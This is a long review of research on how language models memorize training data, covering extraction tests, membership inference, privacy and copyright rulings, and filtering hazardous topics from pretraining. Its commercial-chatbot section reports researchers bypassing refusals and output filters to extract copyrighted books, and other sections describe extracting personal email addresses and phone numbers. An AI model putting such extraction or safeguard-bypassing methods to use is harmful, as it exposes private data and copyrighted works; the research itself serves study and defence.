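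Xu and colleagues clarify which kind of storage is at issue. In their division into rules, atomic facts and excess memorization, a model could lose the excess without losing any facts. They also prove that the three compete for space. If a model can hold $C$ units of information and must recognize all $n$ atomic facts, then roughly

$$C_{\text{rule}}+C_{\text{gen}}+n\log\frac{1}{\beta}\;\le\;C$$

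where $C_{\text{rule}}$ is the least information needed to know the rules, $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the least excess implied by the gap between training and test loss, and $\beta$ is the share of false claims that the model accepts as true. Accepting at most 1 percent of false claims takes at least 6.6 bits per fact. In experiments with small models, adding more rules to learn led to more false claims at a fixed model size, and larger models eased the conflict.

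On this account, a model that has to know arbitrary facts can't avoid some memorization, but it needs only the atomic facts, not the excess. The theorem doesn't show that a learner can separate the facts from the excess. In the theorem, facts arrive as clean statements with nothing irrelevant attached, whereas Brown and colleagues pointed out that a learner with one example can't tell the useful part from the rest. When training and test loss are equal, $C_{\text{gen}}$ is zero and the inequality requires no excess.

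Removing stored detail from a model could show whether the model needed it. *Don't Forget!* reports that changing a small set of parameters, mostly in the lower layers, eliminated memorization in the finished Pythia models. If a model changed in this way predicted new text from rare groups as well as before, the stored passages would have been a by-product. If its accuracy fell only on those groups, as accuracy did when Feldman and Zhang removed memorized photographs, that would be evidence that the model needed the passages, unless better training on the same data could make up the loss.

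Varying the wording would test the theory more directly. If a model stores irrelevant wording because it can't distinguish the relevant part of an example, then training on sixteen differently worded versions of a biography should let it keep the facts and drop the wording, while training on sixteen exact copies should not. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies and found that the models could still supply the personal details. The remaining step is to compare how much wording models keep after training on paraphrases and after training on exact copies, and to check whether the models that keep less predict new biographies less well.

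## What can be extracted from trained models

Most of the evidence that language models store particular texts comes from extraction. Researchers usually take 100 consecutive tokens of a text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 38 English words, long enough that a model rarely gets them all right by luck.

Two extraction attacks are especially well known. Carlini and colleagues presented one on GPT-2 at a security conference in 2021. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT despite its safeguards. The longest exact passage they extracted was just over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

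### How many attempts a passage takes

In the simplest version of the test, the model outputs the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt then always gives the same output, so a passage passes or fails on a single attempt. Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability instead, so their output varies between attempts.

To allow for this, researchers calculate the probability that the model would produce the passage. They run the model once over the known text to get the probability of each correct token, then multiply these to get the probability of the whole passage, without generating any text. If $p$ is that probability, the model produces the passage once in every $1/p$ attempts on average. The table assumes that all 50 correct tokens have the same probability.

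| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 1.7 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | 70,000 |
| 50% | about $10^{-15}$ | $10^{15}$ |

An attacker who wants to be fairly sure of success needs more than the average number of attempts. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, so a 95 percent chance of extracting the passage in the third row takes about 580 attempts.

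Greedy decoding misses some passages that random sampling would find quickly. Suppose a model gives 49 of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 99 percent each, but gives the remaining token 40 percent and a wrong token in the same place 45 percent. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token every time, while random sampling produces the whole passage about once in four attempts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Meta's Llama 1 13B gives the exact text a probability of 14.3 percent, but greedy decoding fails to produce it because a slightly different version has 14.8 percent.

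### Counting near-copies

Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token output as a match if at most five token insertions, deletions or replacements would turn it into the original, because a publisher would probably object to a copied page even if a comma were out of place. Adding up the probabilities of all matching outputs is difficult. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just two tokens in a passage. Estimating the total probability by random sampling can take 100,000 attempts per passage.

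One search method extends the 20 most probable partial outputs at each step with each of their 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. It then adds up the probabilities of the final outputs that are close enough to the original. The sum can miss some near-copies but never overstates their total probability, so it is a minimum.

This search misses few outputs of any importance. A token that is not the model's top choice has a probability of at most one half, so a passage with ten such tokens has a probability below 0.1 percent. Any 50-token output with a probability above 0.1 percent must therefore follow the model's top choice in at least 41 tokens. For the *Gatsby* passage, the search found near-copies with a total probability of at least 71.6 percent, five times that of the exact text.

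The choice of method makes a large difference to the reported rate. These are the shares of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce:

| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Every method gave rates close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model was trained, so the higher counts are not just the result of a looser test.

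### Predictable text and leaked answers

A model can output a training passage without having stored it, because the passage is predictable or the prompt reveals it. Cooper and colleagues give a deliberately absurd example in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it repeated 70.1 percent of them exactly, compared with 70.6 percent of passages written after its training.

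In a method that Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024, a computer searches for a prompt that makes the model output a target text, and the text counts as memorized if the prompt has fewer tokens. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. The search found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token quote from the basketball player Jalen Brunson, who said it in 2026, long after the model was trained. The search had put several of Brunson's words into that prompt.

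Running the same procedure on a control group of texts from outside the training data exposes both problems, and Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. They score each text by the probability that the model would generate it, and rank a candidate $s$ among $N$ control texts:

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

If the candidate was not in the training data, and the researchers chose it in the same way as the controls, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that $\hat p(s)$ is 0.1 percent or less is at most 0.1 percent. With 5,000 controls, a candidate has to beat the fifth-highest of them to reach that level. Researchers don't need to know why a text is easy to produce to use the test. A prompt that leaks the answer, for example, raises the scores of the controls too, so the candidate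 needs a higher score to pass.

On Wikipedia, a ten-token continuation counted as memorized only if its probability was above 95 percent, because the model could often guess ten tokens of text it had never seen. For a fifty-token continuation, the threshold was only about 1 in 112,000. After subtracting the expected false positives, the fifty-token test detected memorization in 2.64 percent of passages and the ten-token test in 1.06 percent, even though the model completes far fewer of the longer passages.

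The test's reliability depends on its controls. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and can't write a new Sherlock Holmes story to serve as a control, so anyone testing the existing ones has to use a looser comparison, such as other mysteries. New books can also contain old text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the 2025 prequel used as the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and the researchers had to remove those passages before setting the threshold.

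Earlier claims that rest on exact matches of fifty tokens or more hold up well by this standard. OLMo 2 completed only one control passage at that length, and it had probably seen that text. Claims based on short matches without controls are not reliable by the same standard. The most prominent recent example is *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu et al., 2026), which reported that additional training lets users extract large parts of copyrighted books from chatbots. Its main measure counts every run of five or more matching words, and its prompts were detailed plot summaries, which can supply names and phrases from the book. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) calls the measurement invalid and mentions that people involved in copyright lawsuits had asked about citing Liu et al. The models may still have memorized the books. Running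 the same prompts and measure on books published after the models' training would show how much of the reported overlap reflects memorization.

### Web text and books from open models

Models usually reproduce only a small share of the passages in their whole training set. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, cite earlier estimates between 0.1 and 10 percent and warn that each is an average for particular models, data and procedures. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports tests of several models with public training data, using about 1,000 prompts from that data and ten attempts at each. OLMo 3 produced the correct next fifty tokens at least once for 1.8 percent of the prompts, and Comma did so for 3.1 percent. Comma succeeded in nearly half of all attempts at passages with ten or more copies in its training data, compared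 with 0.9 percent of attempts at passages that appeared once. Passages that appeared once still made up about two-fifths of Comma's successes because they were much more common.

Averages are a poor guide to any particular book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, calculated the probability that a model would generate each fifty-token passage given the fifty tokens before it, and recorded how much of the book was in passages whose probability exceeded a given threshold. The table shows some results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel whose author was suing Meta.

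| Model | Book | Share in passages with probability ≥ 1% | ≥ 10% | ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3. For most of the 200 books examined, less than 2 percent of the text was in passages that the model had at least a 0.1 percent chance of reproducing. But it had memorized George Orwell's *1984* almost completely, and more than half of that book was in passages that would take an average of four attempts or fewer to extract.

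The test supplies fifty tokens of the real text before each passage, so high coverage does not prove that a model can reproduce a whole book. But Llama 3.1 70B did generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book, starting from the first few words of the first chapter.

The controls support these results. In four books published in 2025, after Llama's training, the only passages above the 0.1 percent threshold were copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of the four, every other passage had a probability below $10^{-15}$. The researchers also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 could reproduce only a few widely copied quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

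The 2025 figures miss a good deal of memorized text because the threshold is far above the controls. Using the lower threshold that matched books allow, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of Coates's book. They found essentially no memorization of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data.

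### Books from commercial chatbots

Companies train their chatbots to refuse to recite copyrighted books, and some also filter the output. Ahmed and colleagues tested how well this worked on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only words in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

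| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest nearly exact passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Gemini and Grok complied with the initial request, although Gemini's protection against reciting copyrighted text sometimes interrupted later output and the researchers had to get around it. The GPT-4.1 run ended when the model refused to continue past the first chapter, so its 4 percent may reflect better safeguards more than less memorization. However, GPT-4.1 sometimes complied with an identical request later. The settings also differed between models, so the table is not a fair ranking.

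*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Most runs recovered 10 percent of the book or less, even though the researchers had mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. Claude produced nearly all of three other books, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The procedure failed at the first step for all four models on a novel published in July 2025, after the models had finished training.

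Much of what the models wrote in these runs was not extraction. GPT-4.1 recovered none of *A Game of Thrones* by this measure, but it wrote a scene with the same characters and events in different words. Under a looser measure, such as counting five-word matches, some of that scene might have counted as memorized.

### Models that fill in blanks

All the models discussed so far write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two 1.1-billion-parameter models, one of each kind, on the same data. They then trained both for one pass over emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and prompted them with the text that came before an email address. They tested 3,000 addresses. For 213 of them,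 the left-to-right model had at least an even chance of producing the address within 10,000 attempts. The diffusion model had that chance for only 16.

The number of addresses recovered depended heavily on the number of steps. LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model, recovered 179 addresses when it filled in one token at a time but only 9 when it filled in all the blanks at once. Its parameters, and therefore what it had stored, were the same in both cases.

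Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, argue that prompting with only the preceding text is the wrong test for a model that can also use the text that follows. They trained LLaDA-8B for five passes over 10,000 documents, then showed it half of each 100-token passage. It completed 0.18 percent of passages exactly when given the first 50 tokens, and 0.41 percent when given the first and last 25.

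The difference was larger for email addresses. After similar training on the Enron emails, LLaDA-8B supplied 16.3 percent of addresses from the preceding text alone and 40.5 percent when only the address was blank. Before that training it could fill in 1.4 percent, so guessing explains very little of the result. An attacker who obtained a copy of the training data with the personal details blacked out could use the surrounding text in the same way.

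Llama 2 7B, a left-to-right model of similar size, produced 35.9 percent of the addresses when given the preceding text. The figure rose to about 50 percent when the researchers used the text after each address to choose among 16 of the model's guesses. Diffusion models therefore still seem to leak somewhat less, but the gap is much smaller than the first comparison suggested. Both studies measured recall of data from a short additional round of training, because the original training data of models like LLaDA is not public.

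### Copying in ordinary use

People who use a chatbot to write a letter or a tutorial may get copied text without trying to extract it. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 everyday writing tasks. They then searched ten terabytes of web text for passages of at least 50 characters that matched the output exactly, excluding text already in the prompt. These matches made up 7 to 15 percent of the output, depending on the model. Real conversations with older chatbots gave similar rates.

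Most of the matches were short. About 2.5 percent of the responses contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. Factual writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia-style articles had the most, at over 27 percent. The longest match came from a request for a tutorial on setting up a web server, a task with few sensible answers.

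Fifty characters is only eight or ten words, so a single match is weak evidence of memorization. Aerni and colleagues compared the models' text with human writing. For short stories and explanations of everyday questions, the human text had less overlap, and the typical human text had none. (Film reviews were an exception on average, because some reviewers had plagiarized.) But people may write less conventionally than chatbots do, so this is not a matched control. A closer match is their comparison of news articles the models wrote about real events from before and after the end of their training. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Roughly half of the overlap in articles about those events would therefore probably have occurred without training on them, through stock phrases and passages from older articles.

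### Extraction and need

Extraction gives a lower bound on what a model stores, since a different prompt or more attempts might recover more. For example, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized over five times as much of *The Da Vinci Code* as it could produce within 100,000 attempts.

Extraction experiments also can't show that storing a passage made the model better at anything, because none of them includes a comparable model that didn't store it. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on both *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, but stored nearly all of *Harry Potter* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*, which suggests that a model can predict fiction well without keeping novels word for word. Storing *Harry Potter* might still help the model predict new web pages, because people quote it constantly, but this is much less plausible for the entire book than for its famous lines.

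The passages that Comma reproduced after seeing them once are closer to the singletons in the theorems of Feldman and of Brown and colleagues, though some may have near-duplicates that an exact count misses. For the others, the theorems explain why a near-optimal learner might have to keep such text, but Comma may have kept it simply because training rewarded doing so.

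## What the stored text means for privacy and the law

The theorems of Feldman and of Brown and colleagues suggest that memorization most threatens the privacy of people whose data is unusual. A near-optimal learner has to store the examples that resemble few others. These might include the records of a hospital's only patient with a particular combination of illnesses, or letters by the only writer in a collection who belongs to a small religious community. A few details are enough to identify such people, and they often have good reasons to keep those details private.

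### Rare people and repeated details

How unusual a text is differs from how many copies of it exist. A supermarket receipt may appear only once in the training data, but there are thousands like it. A news story about a man with an extremely rare disease is unlike most other text, but hundreds of sites may carry it. The theorems concern unusual content, while most experiments on language models count copies.

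The Hubble experiments showed that the number of copies makes a large difference, so someone whose phone number appears at the bottom of every page of a website is at greater risk than someone who posted theirs once.

Unusual content seems to add to the risk. Hayes and colleagues found that the texts easiest to identify as training data tended to be longer and to contain more distinctive words. This finding and the rare-word result of Morris and colleagues both fit the theory. But neither experiment sorted its texts by the kind of person they described, so they can't show whether patients with rare diseases, for example, are more exposed than other patients.

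The risk from a single copy is much higher when a company trains a finished model further on its own records. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) simulated this with two small models and the Enron emails. They mixed 2,000 emails containing phone numbers into 14,500 others and repeated some of the 2,000 up to five times. They then gave each model the text before a phone number and checked whether its most probable continuation was the right number.

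| Copies of the email | Numbers tested | Recovered from Llama 3.2 1B | Recovered from Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| 2 | 250 | 37.6% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 250 | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 250 | 65.2% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 250 | 73.6% | 94.4% |

These rates include any numbers the models already knew or could copy from the prompt. The Enron emails have been public for years, and people put their phone numbers in every signature, so some of the numbers in the first row may have appeared more than once. Guessing probably explains little of the result, since it explained very little in Wang and Asokan's similar experiment with email addresses.

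Repetition raises the risk to each person, but most of the people affected may still be those whose details appear only once. If 90 percent of the numbers appeared once and the rest were spread evenly over the other rows, those appearing once would make up about 83 percent of the numbers recovered in each model.

An attacker also has to know which answers are right. The probability the model assigns to its answer is a good guide. In both models, a correct number had a higher probability than an incorrect one about 91 percent of the time.

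### How well membership inference works

Membership inference reveals less than extraction, because the attacker must already have the text. The author of a public web page suffers little harm if someone learns that a model trained on it. But if a clinic trained a model only on the records of patients with HIV, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

Hayes and colleagues wanted to know how well the attack could work on language models if cost were no obstacle. To attack a model with 140 million parameters, they started with a pool of about 14 million web texts and trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of the pool, so each text was in the training data of about 64 models. For each text, they then checked whether the attacked model's loss was more like that of the models trained on the text or that of the other models.

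They trained models of several sizes in the usual way, with one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter. The attack scored 0.699 on a model with 85 million parameters, its highest score, and 0.553 on one with a billion, with no steady trend between those sizes (guessing scores 0.5). The lower score on the billion-parameter model does not show that size reduces the risk, because larger models were easier to attack when every model had the same amount of data. Additional passes over the data also increased the risk. The attack on a small model scored 0.620 after one pass over its data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much.

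Attacks that use no reference models need far less computation, but in fair tests they often do little better than guessing. Some earlier studies reported scores of about 0.8 for them. Those studies treated texts from before the end of a model's training as members of the training data and later texts as non-members, so the attacks could succeed by detecting differences between older and newer writing. Al Sahili and colleagues cite work showing that a program that only counts words can separate such texts almost perfectly without using the model.

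Al Sahili and colleagues also tested whether membership scores help an attacker extract text. They took 1,000 passages from a public benchmark, each of which appeared once in the training data of GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, generated 20 continuations and used various membership scores to choose among them. Choosing the most probable continuation was right 50.8 percent of the time, and the best of the more elaborate scores was right 51.0 percent. Model size mattered much more, as the simple method was right 70.6 percent of the time with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The benchmark's creators had picked passages that were fairly easy to extract, so these rates are much higher than an attacker could expect on ordinary text.

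Membership scores were more useful for checking the chosen continuation afterward. The best one ranked a true extraction above a false one 88 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for plain probability. This doesn't conflict with the low scores that Hayes and colleagues found, because they had to distinguish between two genuine texts, which is harder than telling a genuine text from one of the model's mistakes.

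### Why an average can mislead

An attack can have a low average score and still pose a serious risk to a few people. Suppose a model completely exposes one person in a hundred and reveals nothing about the others. The attack would score 0.505, which looks like guessing, but in a dataset of a million people it would identify 10,000 with certainty. A more informative measure is how many members an attacker can identify with almost no false positives.

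Hayes and colleagues checked the 1,000 texts that their attack most confidently labeled as training data for the 140-million-parameter model, and found that 713 were labeled correctly. That is well above the 500 expected by chance, but more than a quarter of the labels were wrong, so the attack did not find a group of texts it could identify with near certainty. For many texts, the result also depended on the order of the training data, so a text identified after one training run might be missed after another.

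None of the 713 was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success, while the attack on the Enron phone numbers needed one attempt per number. A developer who tested for only one of these risks could badly misjudge the other.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In the European Union, the rules that apply to a model depend on whether it holds personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people who can be identified, but not anonymous information. In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous.

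In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board answered that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model made to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous. For any other model, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from the model itself must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. So must the likelihood that a user could obtain such data by asking the model questions, intentionally or not.

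The test applies to every person, so a low average risk is not enough to pass it. But it covers only methods that someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should consider the cost and time a method takes, the technology available and what else an attacker might know. Few people would train 128 large models to learn whether one web page was in a dataset, so that attack is less likely to count than typing the beginning of an email into the model, which many people could do. Regulators should also consider what someone with direct access to the model could do. This makes it harder for a developer to rely on a filter between the model and its users, especially if anyone can download the model.

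The EDPB also says a model can hold personal data even though its parameters are only numbers. It describes training data as "absorbed" in the parameters, in a form that may still retain the information even if it looks nothing like the original.

### Whether a model contains a song

Copyright cases have raised a similar question about whether a model that can reproduce a text contains a copy of it. GEMA, a German organization that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled largely in GEMA's favor. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court held that the lyrics are reproduced both when the model memorizes them and when the chatbot outputs them. German law allows copying for text and data mining, and the court accepted that this exception covers assembling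 the training data, but not training the model.

The court based its ruling on the fact that the lyrics could be extracted. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the court was convinced that versions 4 and 4o of OpenAI's model contained the lyrics in reproducible form. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* explains that OpenAI also could not pass responsibility to its users, because the prompts were simple.

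A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled mostly in favor of Stability AI. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued the company over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty withdrew its main copyright claims before the judgment. According to Farmaki (2025), it did so because it could not show that the copying had taken place in the UK and because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced infringing images. Getty was left with the claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the UK.

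The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy need not be a physical object. But she held that it must be or contain a reproduction of the work, and Getty lost on that point, as Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains.

The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court found that the model contained the lyrics. In the London case, Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. An English court could therefore apply the London court's rule to a model that recites a whole novel and reach the opposite result.

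Neither ruling is final. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the legal question was "both novel and important", as CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports, and the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal may settle whether a model has to store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy. OpenAI's appeal was also still pending at the end of July 2026, when the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, whose model generates music. Under that ruling, which isn't final either, Suno may no longer reproduce certain songs or train on them without permission, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de.

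The EU's Court of Justice also has a case, in which the Hungarian news publisher Like Company claims that Google's chatbot reproduced large parts of its articles. A Budapest court has asked the Court of Justice whether training a language model, or the text it generates, counts as reproduction, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*. At the hearing, a judge asked whether Google acknowledged the risk of memorization. Google's lawyer conceded that statistical systems can't rule it out completely, but saw no evidence of it in this case, Eunseo Hong reports for Courthouse News. An adviser to the court has since suggested that Google could be liable for infringing responses, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, but the court does not have to follow that advice.

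### The developers' position

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) is Google's report on a small language model trained with a formal privacy guarantee. In a footnote, Google states its general position that a model does not "contain" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. In Google's account, a model memorizes attributes of the data, which in certain cases make it statistically able to generate some of that data.

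This is a fair description of how models work. A model does not contain a file with a song in it. The same parameters help produce many different texts, and the output depends on the prompt and on chance. The position is also correct about most of the training data, because a large model can store only a tiny fraction of it.

It is less convincing for passages a model can recite. Suppose a model has an even chance of producing a certain fifty-token passage, while a comparable model that never saw the passage would produce it once in $10^{21}$ attempts. The difference is about 69 bits of information, which must be in the parameters. The footnote refers to "information about features of its training data that it does contain". A compressed file doesn't hold a readable copy of a novel either, but few people would say the novel isn't in it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the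 law should call a copy.

The EDPB's test depends on what someone could realistically obtain from a model, and the Munich court relied on lyrics that came out in response to simple prompts. Neither the test nor the ruling clearly covers text that is detectable in a model but almost impossible to extract, such as much of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B.

### What follows if some memorization is unavoidable

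Under the GDPR, a model that isn't anonymous can still be legal, but its developer needs a legal basis for using personal data. One possible basis is a legitimate interest, such as building a chatbot to help users. The developer must then show that there is no less intrusive way to pursue that interest and that people's rights do not outweigh it.

A proof that memorization is unavoidable could give only limited help with the first of these requirements. The theorems apply to learners with close to the best possible accuracy, and a chatbot can be useful without being that accurate. Ordinary training also stores details that no theorem requires, as the experiments on random strings showed. Even if the developer had no alternative, a regulator would still have to weigh the interests of the people affected. That includes considering whether they could reasonably have expected this use of their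 data and whether they knew it was online.

Unavoidable memorization could also make an earlier violation harder to remedy. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, as long as running it involves no personal data. If personal data remains in the model, the violation may affect later use. Another company that deploys the model should check how the developer obtained the data. However, information that has to remain in a model is not necessarily retrievable with reasonable effort, so a model might memorize what the theorems require and still count as anonymous under the EDPB's test.

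The Munich court's reasoning makes it hard for a developer to defend against a copyright claim by arguing that memorization is necessary. If memorized lyrics are a reproduction, the developer needs a license or a legal exception, regardless of why the model memorized them. The theorems would be a poor defense for popular songs anyway, because their lyrics appear on many websites.

The rulings would also require different things of developers. Blocking prompts helped Stability AI because it limited the images users could obtain. It would not be enough under the Munich ruling, which treats memorization inside the model as a reproduction. Hogan Lovells reports that the court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. If that order survives the appeal, OpenAI will have to license the lyrics, remove them from its models or run those models outside Germany. Moving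 the models would not make it lawful to show the lyrics to users in Germany.

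## Whether hazardous knowledge can be left out

The Munich court ordered OpenAI not to store the exact words of nine songs. But the exact words of a document about biological weapons hardly matter, because a paraphrase would be as dangerous. Preventing a model from reproducing such a document word for word is therefore a different task from keeping its information out of the model.

### Wording and content

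A 1,000-token recipe is a harmless example. At the 3 bits per token assumed earlier for ordinary prose, its wording takes about 3,000 bits. The oven temperature takes fewer than 7 of those bits if there are 100 plausible values. A model can lose nearly all of the text and still give the right temperature. It may also have learned the temperature from other recipes, in which case deleting this one would not change its answer.

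Some memorization experiments also show that preventing word-for-word copying may leave a model's knowledge intact. The Hubble models could supply personal details after training on paraphrased biographies, and GPT-4.1 retold a scene from *A Game of Thrones* in different words.

Hazardous knowledge also isn't unneeded in the sense used so far, because a fact about a virus helps a model predict other papers on that virus, though it is useless for almost all other text. The fact becomes unneeded only if the developer decides that the model doesn't have to answer questions about the virus.

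### Why a whole topic may be cheap to omit

Feldman's theorem no longer applies to a topic once the developer has decided to leave it out. A learner can't tell which rare examples are safe to skip, but a developer can recognize a topic from its content without knowing which of its details are useful. Omitting a topic that makes up 0.25 percent of the data lowers average accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points, provided the model does as well as before on everything else. The remaining topics still have long tails, so memorizing rare examples from them helps accuracy as much as before.

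Experiments can test whether the model does as well on everything else. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their filter searched every document for terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Around 92 percent of the training documents passed. A small classifier could then judge the rest by their content and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version of the filter skipped this check and removed every document the list had caught, which was 8.4 percent in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5 percent there. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

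The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

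Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). When they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third. That lead was small even without filtering, which makes it hard to infer how much the same filter would lower a stronger model's score. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

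Broad tests like these could miss damage to neighboring subjects because they include few questions about those subjects. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic. Their models did slightly worse at biology but no worse at other sciences or the humanities. Omitting a topic therefore seems to do little damage to a model's other abilities, and most of that damage seems to be in the subjects closest to the topic.

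Omitting a topic can even help with unrelated subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology articles from a model's Wikipedia training data, and the model became slightly better at subjects such as history and geography. It was trained with the same amount of computation on less varied text.

### Larger models

Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Most filters remove whole documents, but theirs could also hide individual tokens, such as those in a medical sentence within an article about farming. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both effects grew with model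 size.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suspect that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from text on other subjects. A larger model has already learned this, so improving further in virology, for example, depends more on training on text about virology.

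These comparisons are with an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger filtered models still did better than the smaller ones on the topics left out of their training. As models get larger, filtering can therefore remove a growing share of what they would have known about a topic while their absolute knowledge of it still increases, and the absolute level matters more for judging danger.

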